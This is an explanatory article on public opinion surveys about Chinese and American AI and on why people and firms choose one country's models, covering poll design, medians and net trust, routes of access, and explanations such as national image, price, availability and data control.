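# Public trust in Chinese and American technology and the choice of foreign AI models

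## What surveys measure and how people come to use a foreign AI model

Companies in the United States and China make most of the AI models that people use, so someone in Brazil, France or Kenya who asks a chatbot for help is usually relying on a foreign model. (The model is the trained program that reads a request and writes the reply; the chatbot is the app around it.) Pollsters now regularly ask people in many countries what they think of the two powers and their AI. The same person can dislike China, believe that it makes the best AI, distrust Chinese models and use one every day. People also use American models they distrust. In 2026 the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, most of those who said they distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.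 Such answers can be consistent, because what people think of a country, how good they think its AI is, whether they trust it and whether they use it are separate questions, and quite often somebody else has picked the model for them.

In December 2026 the leading American makers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and whose newest model is GPT-6.2 Astra; Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5.2; Google, with Gemini 4; and xAI, with Grok. The best-known Chinese makers are DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, Z.ai with GLM, and Moonshot AI with Kimi. The American firms keep the parameters of their strongest models private. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Chinese firms publish the parameters of many of their models, so anyone with a suitable computer can download and run them. Such models are usually called open-weight. The best open-weight models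 are currently Chinese, and they trail the best American models by some months.

### Six questions that headlines run together

| Measure | Sample question | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability | Is your opinion of China favourable or unfavourable? | The country as a whole |
| Perceived capability | Which country is more advanced in AI, the United States or China? | Who seems to be ahead |
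| Trust in a country as regulator | How much do you trust China to regulate AI effectively? | The conduct of a state |
| Trust in a country's models | How much do you trust AI models made in China? | The products |
| Stated willingness | Would you use an AI assistant made in China? | A guess about one's own behaviour |
| Actual use | Which AI assistants did you use in the past week? | Behaviour |

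The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has asked the favourability question for more than twenty years. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports the combined share of respondents who chose the top two of four answers, which ran from very favourable to very unfavourable. In Britain, 8% had a very favourable opinion of China and 38% a somewhat favourable one, for a favourability of 46%. The question does not mention technology, so a respondent may be thinking of trade, Xi Jinping or a holiday in China.

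Perceived capability, which may differ from actual capability, is trickier to measure. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of Americans said that China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the United States was. Public First also polled Americans in the first half of 2026 and found nearly the reverse, with 51% putting their own country ahead and 24% putting China ahead, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. Part of the difference probably comes from the answer options, since Pew let people say that the two countries were equal (18% did) or that they were not sure (33%). But even among those who picked a country, Pew's respondents favoured China by three to one and Public First's favoured the United States by two to one. The wording may also matter. Pew asked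 about "developing" AI, whereas *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) described the Public First result in terms of dominance, and a person could easily think one country dominant and the other more advanced. The two organisations also drew different samples.

Trust in a country to regulate AI is a judgement of the state rather than of its AI. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked how much trust people had in the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Someone may believe that Beijing tightly controls its AI companies and distrust their products for that reason. The wording of the question also matters. In March 2025, 44% of Americans told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index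 Report* (2026), a yearly collection of data on the field, reports that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate it responsibly.

Questions about AI models are closer to the product, but pollsters ask them in two ways. Public First asked about models by country of origin. The polling company Morning Consult tracks trust in brands, and its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) records rising trust in ChatGPT and Gemini in nearly every market it covers. People who trust a brand may not know or care where it comes from, so a trust score for ChatGPT does not measure trust in American AI.

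Survey answers about willingness to use a model don't commit respondents to anything. Someone may say they would never use a Chinese model when no one has offered them a cheap one, or say they would use one and never switch. Actual use is stronger evidence, but surveys of it depend on people remembering and recognising what they used. Records such as downloads or network traffic avoid that problem, but they count devices or quantities of text and don't show why people use a model. Trust and use can also move in different directions. Morning Consult found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened, while reported use kept rising.

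### General trust in AI names no country

Many polls measure only whether people trust AI in general, not any of these six things. The best-known recent figures come from the public relations firm Edelman, which surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. In Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), published that November, 87% of respondents in China trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Respondents rated "artificial intelligence" as a technology, with no company or country named, on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust.

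The 87% figure measures trust in AI generally, so it can't be read as support for Chinese AI in particular. The respondents lived in mainland China, where most of the AI in daily life is Chinese, while Americans answering the same question were more likely to have ChatGPT in mind. The two publics were probably judging different products. The problem is clearest in Brazil, which has no leading AI developer. The two thirds of Brazilians who trust AI must largely be trusting foreign AI, but the survey answer doesn't show whether they mean OpenAI's or DeepSeek's.

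Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reported the poll as showing a divide that could matter in the contest for technological leadership. It might matter if enthusiasm at home speeds up adoption there, but it has no direct bearing on what a third country will choose. The story's percentages, 54% for China and 17% for the United States, come from a separate question in the same poll, on whether people embrace or reject the growing use of AI. In China, the share of people who trust AI and the share who embrace its growing use differ by 33 points.

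An earlier publication, Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), puts trust in AI at 72% in China and the same 32% in the United States. The 72% and 87% figures for China come from separate surveys, so the gap between them is not reliable evidence of a sharp rise within a few months. Edelman's own comparison is with November 2023, and it shows a rise of nine points in China and two in the United States. The poll also leaves the direction of cause unclear. In Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States, people who said that generative AI had helped them understand complex ideas were 36 to 45 points more likely to trust AI than people who had noticed no effect. Edelman's heading for these results is that trust powers adoption, but they fit the opposite order at least as well, in which people come to trust AI after trying it and finding that it works.

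### Three routes to a foreign model

The familiar way to use an AI model is through its maker's own app or website, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The user chooses the model and types a question, and computers controlled by the maker send back the answer. Makers commonly offer a basic version for free and charge the user a subscription for a better one. The maker receives everything the user types, and the laws that apply to the maker and its data centres determine which authorities can demand a copy.

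Developers more often use an application programming interface (API), a paid connection through which one program sends text to another and gets a reply. For example, a bank that wants an assistant on its website opens an account with a model's maker. When a customer types a question, the bank's software forwards it to the maker's computers, the model writes a reply, and the bank displays the reply under its own name. The bank chooses the model and pays for it, usually in proportion to the amount of text. Both the bank and the maker can see the question, though the bank can remove sensitive parts before forwarding it. The customer may never learn which model the bank uses.

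The maker of an open-weight model can have no further role after publishing the parameters. Someone else downloads them and runs the model on their own or rented computers, which is called hosting. The host might be a cloud company that sells access to dozens of models, a hospital, or a student with a powerful desktop computer. Whoever sets up the service chooses the model and pays for the computing, and the maker often earns nothing. The host and any separate firm that runs the service can see the data, but the maker normally can't. A Chinese model in a Frankfurt data centre need not send any data to China, although its Chinese training still shapes its answers. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether the public objects to the maker or to losing control of the data.

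Public opinion is hard to connect with use because people choose a model directly only when they use its maker's app. Otherwise a developer or purchasing department chooses, and public feeling matters only if they share it or worry about customers who do. Semafor reported in November 2025, for example, that Silicon Valley startups were increasingly running on cheaper Chinese models. Surveys may miss this kind of use. A woman in Lyon who sincerely says she has never used Chinese AI may have spent ten minutes that morning with her phone company's help desk, which runs on Qwen. App download figures would miss her too. A count of open-weight downloads might include the phone company, but only as a single download, without showing how many customers use the model through it.

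### Medians, pluralities, net trust and samples

Suppose a pollster asks people in five countries whether they trust models from an imaginary country X, and the shares who do are 15%, 25%, 40%, 55% and 80%. The median is the middle number when the shares are listed in order, here 40%. (The average is 43%.) If trust in the last country rose from 80% to 95%, the median would stay the same. It would also stay the same if that country had a billion inhabitants, because this kind of median gives every country equal weight, whatever its population.

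In the middle country, 40% trust the models, 35% distrust them and 25% are not sure. Trust is the plurality answer, meaning the most common one but not a majority. Net trust is 40 minus 35, or +5. A country where 10% trust the models, 5% distrust them and 85% have no opinion would also score +5, but a company hoping to sell there would mostly face people with no opinion rather than a divided public.

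Published results go wrong on each of these points. The Next Web wrote that a "clear majority" in 11 of the 15 countries Public First polled put China ahead on AI. But the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce gives the share in three of those 11, Canada, Britain and France, as "at least 40%", which may not be a majority. Net trust in Chinese models across the same poll was −8, which on its own suggests mild distrust, but The Next Web describes both strong trust and strong distrust.

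Medians across countries are easy to misread. In the 25-country survey by Poushter and colleagues, the median share of people who trusted the European Union to regulate AI was 53%, the median share who distrusted it was 34%, and the median share who were unsure was 15%. These add up to 102% because the middle country on one answer is rarely the middle country on another. For the same reason, subtracting median distrust from median trust does not give the median of the countries' net trust. Medians can also differ because they cover different countries. Schulman and colleagues use 20 countries to show change since 2023 and 36 for some of their current comparisons, so a difference between a 20-country median and a 36-country median may be due only to the 16 additional countries.

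Surveys also differ in who answers them. Researchers running a nationally representative survey try to give nearly every adult a chance of selection, then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. For the 2025 study, Poushter and colleagues used telephone interviews in richer countries, mostly face-to-face interviews elsewhere, and an American panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Such samples still only approximate the population. Schulman and colleagues put the response rate for the American panel's March 2026 wave at about 3%, after accounting for everyone who had declined to join or had dropped out. Edelman surveyed online with quotas for age, gender and region, and warns that such samples tend to be younger, more urban and better-off where fewer people have internet access. Public First's "world" covers only 15 countries,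 listed by GZERO Media (2026). Eight are advanced economies, and China is not included.

A large survey can still sample the wrong people. Anthropic's study of attitudes to AI had 81,000 participants, but *Do people trust AI?*, an essay for public relations staff, points out that all of them used Claude. The study's design therefore excluded people who refused to use an American model. A panel of software developers would be just as poor a guide to public opinion. But developers are much closer than the public to the decision about which model runs a bank's assistant or a phone company's help desk, so a survey of a few hundred of them could be more informative about that choice than a national poll.

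## Five explanations of why people choose one country's AI models

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, examined why Chinese chatbots are more popular in some countries than in others. Using estimates of visits to AI websites from 135 countries, the researchers considered price, the number of languages each model supports, and the efforts of Chinese and American embassies to promote cooperation on AI. None of these explained the pattern well, and Wang and Siler-Evans concluded that "the question of what actually drives user choices remains open". They did not compare use with public opinion of the two countries or with users' worries about where their data goes.

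Some researchers believe that people's opinion of a country carries over to its AI. Others believe that people prefer AI from their own country and settle for a foreign model when there isn't a domestic one. Officials tend to emphasize which models governments and phone makers make available, startup founders talk about cost, and people with sensitive data talk about who else can read it or shut off the service. The same fact often fits several of these explanations, so distinguishing them requires predictions that only one of them makes.

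### National image

The idea that buyers judge a product by its country is much older than AI. Marketing scholars usually credit it to either the psychologist Ernest Dichter, who wrote about it in 1962, or Robert Schooler, who tested it in 1965. Schooler gave groups of students in Guatemala the same juice and cloth but changed the country on the label. The students rated the goods lower when the label named Costa Rica or El Salvador than when it named Guatemala or Mexico. Only the label differed, so the difference in ratings was a country-of-origin effect. Research on such effects began to grow quickly in the 1980s, and by one estimate scholars have published more than a thousand articles on them.

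A country-of-origin label can influence buyers in two ways. They may treat it as a clue to quality, as when someone who knows nothing about cars assumes that a German one is well built. The label may also evoke feelings about the country that have little to do with the product, so that a buyer admits the car is good but still refuses to buy it. If someone admires Chinese AI but dislikes China, the first effect makes them more likely to choose a Chinese model and the second makes them less likely to.

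The argument for AI is that users can't easily tell whether an answer leaves something out for political reasons, or whether the company keeps their conversations. If they know which country a model comes from, they can rely on what they already think of that country. If the resulting liking or dislike is strong enough, they open a different app. Cheng (2026), in the abstract of a seminar at the University of Hong Kong, argues that people judge AI partly by "the geopolitical identity it represents", and traces how stories of being a victim of foreign sanctions affect people's views of foreign AI.

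Some pollsters and executives think something similar is happening to American goods in general. MediaPost's *Global Consumers Are Losing Trust In U.S. Brands, Survey Says* reports that the polling company Ipsos found brands lost an average of 20 points in trust and purchase intention abroad when people saw them as American. In Axios' *Trump's trade war bruises Brand USA* (2025), McDonald's head Chris Kempczinski says that "the aura around America has dimmed a bit".

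But Kempczinski added that sales were holding up, and this explanation is weakest in linking feelings to behaviour. Axios also mentions Brown-Forman, which makes Jack Daniel's whiskey and did lose sales. However, several Canadian provinces took American alcohol off the shelves in 2025, so Canadians may have stopped buying Jack Daniel's because they were angry with Washington or simply because they couldn't find it in the shops. With AI, too, a label might change how people feel about a chatbot without changing what they do with it. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that a chatbot's supposed nationality made no difference to how well it persuaded people.

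If national image matters, use of a country's models should rise after opinion of that country rises and fall after it falls, even when the models, their prices and access to them stay the same. Within a country, the people who changed their minds should be the ones who switch. Large recent shifts in opinion make this easier to test. Michigan Public (2026) reported that China was more popular than the United States in 25 of the 36 places in Pew's 2026 survey. The order of events matters because someone who enjoys using DeepSeek may come to think better of China, which would produce the same correlation.

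### Own-country preference

People outside China and the United States may prefer AI from their own country to AI from either. Marketing researchers call the general tendency to favour domestic goods "domestic country bias", and several have looked for it in AI. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) reports four studies in which consumers were more willing to adopt content from a domestic AI system than from a foreign one. The Next Web reports that people in the Public First poll trusted their own country's models most, followed by Japan's, with American models just behind.

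Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, offer the most detailed account of why this might happen. They separate cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, from affective trust, an emotional bond with it. Users can't inspect a model, so they look to the institutions around it. People who trust their own government and regulators extend some of that trust to the companies those regulators supervise. The domestic model then seems safer and more reliable, and users may also become emotionally attached to it as a symbol of the nation.

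Huang and colleagues expect the opposite from people who have little trust in their own institutions. Official approval does not make a model more attractive to them, and a foreign model may appeal because it is further from the domestic authorities. When China makes ChatGPT hard to reach, for example, citizens who trust the state may take this as a sign that ChatGPT is unsafe, while those who don't may decide that it must be worth having. The explanation requires only that most people trust institutions at home more than those abroad, which is likelier in some countries than in others.

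Another version of this explanation relies less on government and more on identity. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* links Chinese users' trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT to national identity. *Confidence and country* (2026), a study of consumer goods, found that people favoured domestic products more when they were confident about the economy, and that a stronger sense of national identity accounted for the link. If the same holds for AI, the preference for domestic models should weaken when people lose confidence in the economy, whereas we would expect it to strengthen if buying domestic were mainly a reaction to hard times.

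One problem is that a domestic model may be better for domestic users, for example at handling local idioms or explaining how the tax office works. A Chinese user who picks DeepSeek because it writes better Chinese is choosing on performance, and would pick a foreign model if it wrote better still. Evidence from China also has a second problem because the government restricts the main American alternatives.

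Most countries have no leading AI company, so a preference for domestic models does little to predict whether people there will choose American or Chinese ones. If people do have this preference, a good domestic model should draw users from both American and Chinese rivals, including users who think well of both countries, even if it is no cheaper or better. People should also prefer it when it runs on rented computers abroad. If they lose interest once they learn that their data leaves the country, they probably wanted control over the data.

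### Availability

DeepSeek does well in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American AI services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) concludes that adoption is "shaped as much by access and availability as by model quality". A user in Havana may like China, but that explains little about their choice of DeepSeek if ChatGPT isn't available.

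Companies, governments and employers make several decisions before the user chooses a model. An AI company decides which countries to serve, sometimes under orders from its government, and the user's own government may block the service. An employer decides what staff can install on their work computers, and a phone maker chooses the assistant that comes with the phone. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that Australia, Germany and the United States have sought to limit the use of DeepSeek, and that Microsoft has banned its own employees from using it. It also reports that in many places DeepSeek's popularity went along with its being the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. This explanation also assumes that most people who could look for an alternative don't bother. A man in Lagos who buys a phone because it's cheap may therefore start using Chinese AI without forming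 an opinion of it.

Some American officials see the contest with China as a race to win users first. Georgetown Law's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* quotes Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who describe it as "more about diffusion, embedding American systems abroad before rivals can spread their own". The Trump administration has a programme to promote exports of what it calls the full American AI technology stack, according to Brookings. Getting there first is worth the effort only if early users stay. Schools and ministries might stay if they build their services around one company's models and would have to pay to rebuild them. But a chatbot user can switch apps in about a minute, and Wang and Siler-Evans warn that the American lead could disappear quickly if switching stays that easy. They also doubt that embassies have much influence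 on everyday users.

Microsoft has a stake in the subject because it sells American AI around the world. Its own report also indicates that availability is only part of the explanation. ChatGPT was already available in South Korea when use surged there. Microsoft attributes the surge partly to government policy, but also to newer OpenAI models that were much better at Korean and to a craze for making cartoon-style pictures with ChatGPT.

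When a government lifts a ban or a phone maker changes its default assistant, use should change soon after, even if opinions of both countries stay the same and the rival apps remain free. Two people with the same opinions and income should use different models if they have different phones. A large effect from defaults would be stronger evidence that opinion matters little than a large effect from bans, because a ban removes a choice while a default only makes one easier.

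### Price and performance

Lindy, a San Francisco startup whose AI assistants manage people's email and calendars, used to rely on Anthropic's models, but the bill grew larger than the payroll for more than two dozen employees. In June 2026 Flo Crivello, who runs the company, moved all of its traffic to a DeepSeek model. He says in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that the model "was just 10x cheaper", which made switching "a very, very simple business decision".

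Crivello's reasoning works if a buyer can tell whether a model does the job, several models do it well enough, and the cheapest of those is much cheaper than the rest. Eugene Cheah, whose company Featherless gives customers access to some 30,000 models, compared the choice to one between a Ferrari and a Honda in an interview with NPR. Many customers are happy to be one generation behind the best model, and as the gap shrinks they have less reason to pay for the best. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, has described Alibaba's Qwen as good, fast and cheap. Victor Su-Ortiz, who markets models for the Shanghai company MiniMax and so has a commercial interest, recommends sending repetitive coding work to a cheap model and keeping expensive ones for difficult reasoning. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, also cited rising costs when he explained to Quartz (2026) why Chinese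 models had become attractive to American companies.

Jon Gordner, who runs a very young software company called Comment.io, told NPR that saving a few dollars wasn't worth it if his company then spent two or three weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. He and Crivello may both be weighing the savings against the cost of extra mistakes, and reach different answers because their AI bills differ. Suppose one startup spends $20,000 a month on an American model and could get the work done for $2,000 with a Chinese one. If the extra mistakes take up two weeks of an engineer's time each month, at $4,000 a week, the startup still comes out $10,000 ahead. A second startup that spends only $2,000 a month would save $1,800 and lose $8,000, so it would be better off keeping the American model, whatever its founders think of China. Gordner said that American companies were currently subsidising his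 subscriptions, and that it would make more sense to evaluate Chinese models once the discounts ended.

Price can't explain much of the choice among people who use free chatbots. Wang and Siler-Evans note that all the mainstream models they examined had a free version and that most users never encounter the price difference. They suspect that performance was the main barrier to Chinese models until DeepSeek's R1 model narrowed the gap in January 2025. Microsoft, however, attributes DeepSeek's success in poorer countries partly to its lack of fees. Both explanations can be true where a free version of ChatGPT is unavailable or its limits are too tight. Elsewhere, a free Chinese chatbot has no obvious price advantage over a free American one, so its users must have some other reason for choosing it.

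The distinctive prediction is that people who dislike a model's country of origin will switch to the model after a price cut or a better release as readily as people who like that country, provided they have the same work to do. Both groups should leave just as readily when a rival does better. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, expects something similar. He told NPR that he was pessimistic about the Chinese models' prospects only because he assumed that American firms would respond with competitive offers.

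### Control

The company that hosts a model can see what users type and cut off their access, and a government with authority over that company may be able to do both. People who worry about this may not care which country trained the model. When they say they distrust Chinese AI, they may mean only that they distrust Chinese hosting.

In July, a person interviewed by Fortune (2026) argued for running a model locally because "everything will stay in that computer and will not go to any company", which includes American companies as well as Chinese ones. In August, Fortune (2026) listed among the attractions of open-weight models greater assurance that nobody is using a firm's data to train a potentially competing product. An American firm with that worry may be thinking of OpenAI rather than China.

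Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, has a similar concern and opposes using Chinese models. He told Fortune that startups that adopt them "risk severe data sovereignty violations" by exposing their code and their users' data. His warning applies less when a startup runs the model itself, although a downloaded model could still write insecure code. A suitable computer also costs about $30,000, according to the supporter of local models whom Fortune interviewed. Many American companies instead pay a host such as Featherless or OpenRouter to keep their data in the United States, NPR reports.

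The fear of a cut-off applies most clearly to American models. In mid-June 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models. Shares in Chinese AI companies soared, and those of Zhipu, which makes GLM, rose by as much as 48%, according to The Washington Post's *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices*. Investors evidently thought that some customers would now seek alternatives to American models. Brookings described the order as an act of arson against the administration's own export strategy. The models returned on 1 July, but foreign companies that had built products on them had learned that Washington could cut off their access. Nobody can remotely withdraw a Chinese model that a company has already downloaded, though its maker could decline to publish the next version.

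More than three quarters of the people in the Public First poll thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, The Next Web reported. Most of them probably feel that their own country's law protects them. But a journalist who fears her own government could reasonably feel safer with her data on a server abroad. In this explanation, location therefore matters because it helps determine who has power over the user.

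If control is what people want, their distrust of a foreign model, whether American or Chinese, should fall sharply when the same model, at the same price, moves to computers run by the user or a trusted local firm. After a cut-off like the one in June, we should also see companies in countries friendly to the United States move towards models they can download, even when those models are Chinese and the companies' opinion of China hasn't improved.

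### Predictions that separate the explanations

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Why the other four don't predict it |
|---|---|---|
| National image | Use of a country's models rises or falls after opinion of that country does | Price, quality, access and hosting are unchanged, and no domestic model has appeared |
| Own-country preference | A domestic model takes users from American and Chinese rivals alike, even if it runs abroad | It is no cheaper or better, opinion of both powers is unchanged, and the data still leaves the country |
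| Availability | A new phone default changes use among people whose opinions stay the same | The rival apps are still free, just as good and made in the same countries |
| Price and performance | After a price cut or a better release, people who dislike the maker's country switch as readily as those who like it | Access and hosting are unchanged, and feelings about the country should have held some people back |
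| Control | Distrust fades when the same foreign model runs on computers the user controls | The maker, its country, the price and the quality are unchanged |

These predictions each assume a single change, but real events usually involve several at once. When DeepSeek released R1, Chinese AI became better, cheaper and more famous in the same week. Maps of DeepSeek use are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Russia is on good terms with China, has poor access to American services and is less wealthy than most of Western Europe, so national image, availability and price explain heavy use of DeepSeek there about equally well. Surveys before and after a change can help separate the explanations, as can experiments that vary only the label, the price or the hosting.

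### Where the explanations fit together and where they conflict

All five explanations could apply to a single decision. For example, a hypothetical hospital in Milan wants an AI system to summarise patients' records. Its lawyers rule out services that send records abroad, which leaves models that the hospital can run itself. The technical staff test these on Italian medical notes and reject the ones that make too many mistakes. Two models pass, one Chinese and one European, and the Chinese model is slightly cheaper to run. The board chooses the European one, partly out of loyalty and partly because a newspaper might criticise the hospital for choosing the Chinese one. It is more useful to ask how much each factor would have to change before the hospital chose differently than to ask which explanation is the true one.

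The disagreement can be put in terms of money. Let S be what a buyer would save each month by using a Chinese model instead of an equally good American one, and let A be the most she would pay each month to avoid the Chinese model. She switches if S is greater than A. If price and performance decide everything, A is close to zero. If national image matters, A depends on what she thinks of China compared with the United States. If control matters, A is large when her data would go to China and small when the model runs on her own computers. If people prefer their own country's models, she would also pay to replace the American model with a domestic one. If availability decides, her employer or phone company chooses the model for her.

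The national image and control explanations predict different changes in A when the model moves to a computer in the user's own country. If most of the aversion disappears, hosting companies can solve the problem. If most of it remains, Chinese makers will have to wait for opinion of China to improve or offer a larger discount. National image and own-country preference are harder to separate in the two countries that make most of the models. An American may prefer Claude to DeepSeek out of loyalty to American products or dislike of China. Countries such as Brazil or Kenya give a cleaner comparison between the two powers, and countries with a serious AI company of their own, such as France with Mistral, are better for testing whether people prefer their own country's models.

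The availability explanation can overlap with the explanations that rest on opinion, since governments may ban an app partly because voters distrust the country it comes from. A study of individuals could then find that personal opinion makes no difference to use, even though public opinion had already limited use by helping to bring about the ban. Companies can also respond to public opinion without sharing it. NPR found that many firms using Chinese models were wary of advertising the fact because of political sensitivities. Public opinion of China had therefore affected what these firms told their customers, but had not stopped them from using the models.

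## Does a good opinion of a country carry over to its technology and its handling of AI?

The national image explanation depends on people carrying their opinion of a country over to its AI. Pew's surveys allow a partial check, because Pew asks for people's general opinion of the United States and China and also asks specific questions, such as whether each government respects personal freedoms and whether people trust it to regulate AI. General opinion of both countries changed a lot between 2023 and 2026, so if opinion carries over, answers to the specific questions should have changed with it.

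### China overtakes the United States in general opinion

Schulman and colleagues draw on interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. In 25 countries, more people had a favourable opinion of China than of the United States. The opposite was true in Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland, and the two were about level in Britain, Colombia, Brazil, Ghana and Hungary.

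The medians for the 20 countries surveyed every year since 2023 show how this came about.

| Median across the same 20 countries | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to the United States | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| Favourable to China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Confidence in the US president | 54% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Confidence in Xi Jinping | 19% | 19% | 25% | 31% |

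The American median fell by 22 points and the Chinese one rose by 14, so the American decline accounts for more of the reversal. When Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, confidence in the US president dropped by 15 points, but favourability towards the United States dropped by only six. A year later, the two fell by similar amounts. Many people seem to have judged the country separately from its leader at first and then stopped doing so.

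The national patterns behind the medians differ widely. In Canada, favourability towards the United States fell from 57% to 33% in three years, while favourability towards China rose from 14% to 44%. Nigerians also prefer China by a similar margin, but 63% of them like the United States and 78% like China. Those shares add up to 141%, so at least 41% of Nigerians must like both. The Canadian shares add up to only 77%, so perhaps few Canadians like both. More people like the United States than China in India (45% to 23%) and Japan (50% to 11%).

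China is generally more popular in poorer countries. In *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally*, Silver, Schulman and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of −0.50 between a country's income per person and its favourability towards China. (At −1, all the countries would lie on a single downward line, and at 0 there would be no straight-line relationship.) Income therefore accounts statistically for about a quarter (0.50 squared) of the differences in favourability between countries. Singapore is the clearest exception, with the highest income per person in the survey and 73% of its people viewing China favourably.

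Pew also asked people in 17 middle-income countries about foreign policy. A median of 69% called China a reliable partner and 49% said the same of the United States, while 75% thought that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs and 45% thought that China does. Answers varied widely within Asia: 84% of people in Pakistan called China reliable and 36% called the United States reliable, compared with 42% and 81% in the Philippines.

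### Liking China without thinking that it respects freedoms

The United States still does better than China when Pew asks whether each government respects its people's personal freedoms. Across the 36 countries, a median of 39% said the American government does and 26% said the Chinese government does. The medians for those who said it does not were nearly equal, at 56% for the United States and 58% for China, so China's lower score is probably partly due to more people having no opinion about it.

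Canadians prefer China in general, but 34% say that the American government respects freedoms and only 13% say that the Chinese government does. The Japanese favor the United States on both questions, with 61% saying that the American government respects freedoms and 6% saying that the Chinese government does. In Nigeria 71% think that China respects freedoms. In India 34% think so, which is more than the 23% who like China, so much of the Indian dislike must have another cause, probably the two countries' border dispute. In several countries, including Mexico, Indonesia, Malaysia and Bangladesh, more people think that China respects freedoms than think that the United States does.

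Pew also asked this question in 2021, which allows a rough test. The table below compares changes in general opinion from 2023 to 2026 with changes in answers to the freedoms question from 2021 to 2026, in percentage points. It covers seven countries where both changed.

| Country | Favourable to the US | US respects freedoms | Favourable to China | China respects freedoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
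| Canada | −24 | −26 | +30 | +6 |
| Spain | −25 | −27 | +26 | +9 |
| Britain | −18 | −18 | +19 | +8 |
| Italy | −29 | −25 | +15 | +6 |
| Netherlands | −33 | −29 | +14 | +4 |
| Germany | −30 | −28 | +14 | +1 |
| France | −25 | −26 | +14 | +1 |

The two American columns match almost point for point, but the two Chinese columns differ. General opinion of China rose between about twice as much as the freedoms score (in Britain) and 14 times as much (in France and Germany). People in these countries may have warmed to China because it looks better compared with the US government, or because of trade or cheap electric cars, without changing their minds about how the Chinese government treats its citizens.

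The starting years differ, so small differences in the table mean little. The close match on the American side doesn't prove that dislike of the country spread to the question about freedoms, because people could easily have disapproved of something the American government did and then come to dislike the country. The Chinese results matter for AI because a person who worries that Chinese officials could read her chatbot conversations has a concern close to the freedoms question. China's score on that question has improved only slightly, even though its image has improved a lot.

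### Pew's technology questions are out of date

In 2023 Pew asked people in 24 countries to rate the technological achievements of China and the United States. It also asked some of them about the quality and price of each country's technology products and whether the companies protect personal data. These questions suit the subject better than favourability ratings do, because respondents can say that Chinese products are cheap and well made but that the companies don't protect personal data. However, Pew collected the answers before DeepSeek's R1 appeared and before China overtook the United States in general opinion, and respondents were probably thinking of phones and apps rather than AI models. Pew's 2026 reports on the two countries and on AI don't appear to repeat the questions.

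The newest comparison covers only the United States, where 36% of people put China ahead in AI in Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey and 27% had a favourable opinion of China that spring. Some of those who put China ahead must therefore not have a favourable opinion of it. In 2025, only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI. EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* reports that 43% of Americans think it extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI. Many of them presumably worry about China's apparent lead.

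The American case suggests that people's views of a country's technological capability depend little on whether they like the country. They can get an impression of who is ahead from the news. Feelings about China can have more influence on whether people trust it to regulate AI, because hardly anyone outside China knows what its AI rules require or how officials enforce them.

### Trust to regulate AI in 2025

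Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a chapter of the 2025 report by Poushter and colleagues, covers 25 countries. Across these countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. A median of 34% distrusted the European Union, 48% distrusted the United States and 60% distrusted China.

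The European Union's lead comes partly from trust outside its member countries. A median of 54% trusted the EU in the nine member countries surveyed, compared with 48% elsewhere, and Americans trusted it (43%) about as much as their own country (44%). Trust varied widely by country. Around seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU, compared with about four in ten Greeks and Italians and roughly a third or less of people in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil.

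At least six in ten people trusted the United States in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, and at least half did in South Korea, Hungary, Indonesia and South Africa. People in most of the European countries distrusted it. More people trusted China than distrusted it in only four countries, which were Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia. In Japan, 7% of people trusted China.

All four countries that trusted China also trusted the United States, and in Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia majorities trusted the EU as well. People there may have confidence in large foreign powers generally, or in AI. Attitudes to AI clearly play a part. In Mexico, 56% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted China to regulate it, compared with 32% of those who were more concerned than excited. The same division appears in Brazil over the United States (58% and 30%) and in Greece over the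 EU (62% and 30%). People who think AI is basically good have less reason to demand much of whoever regulates it.

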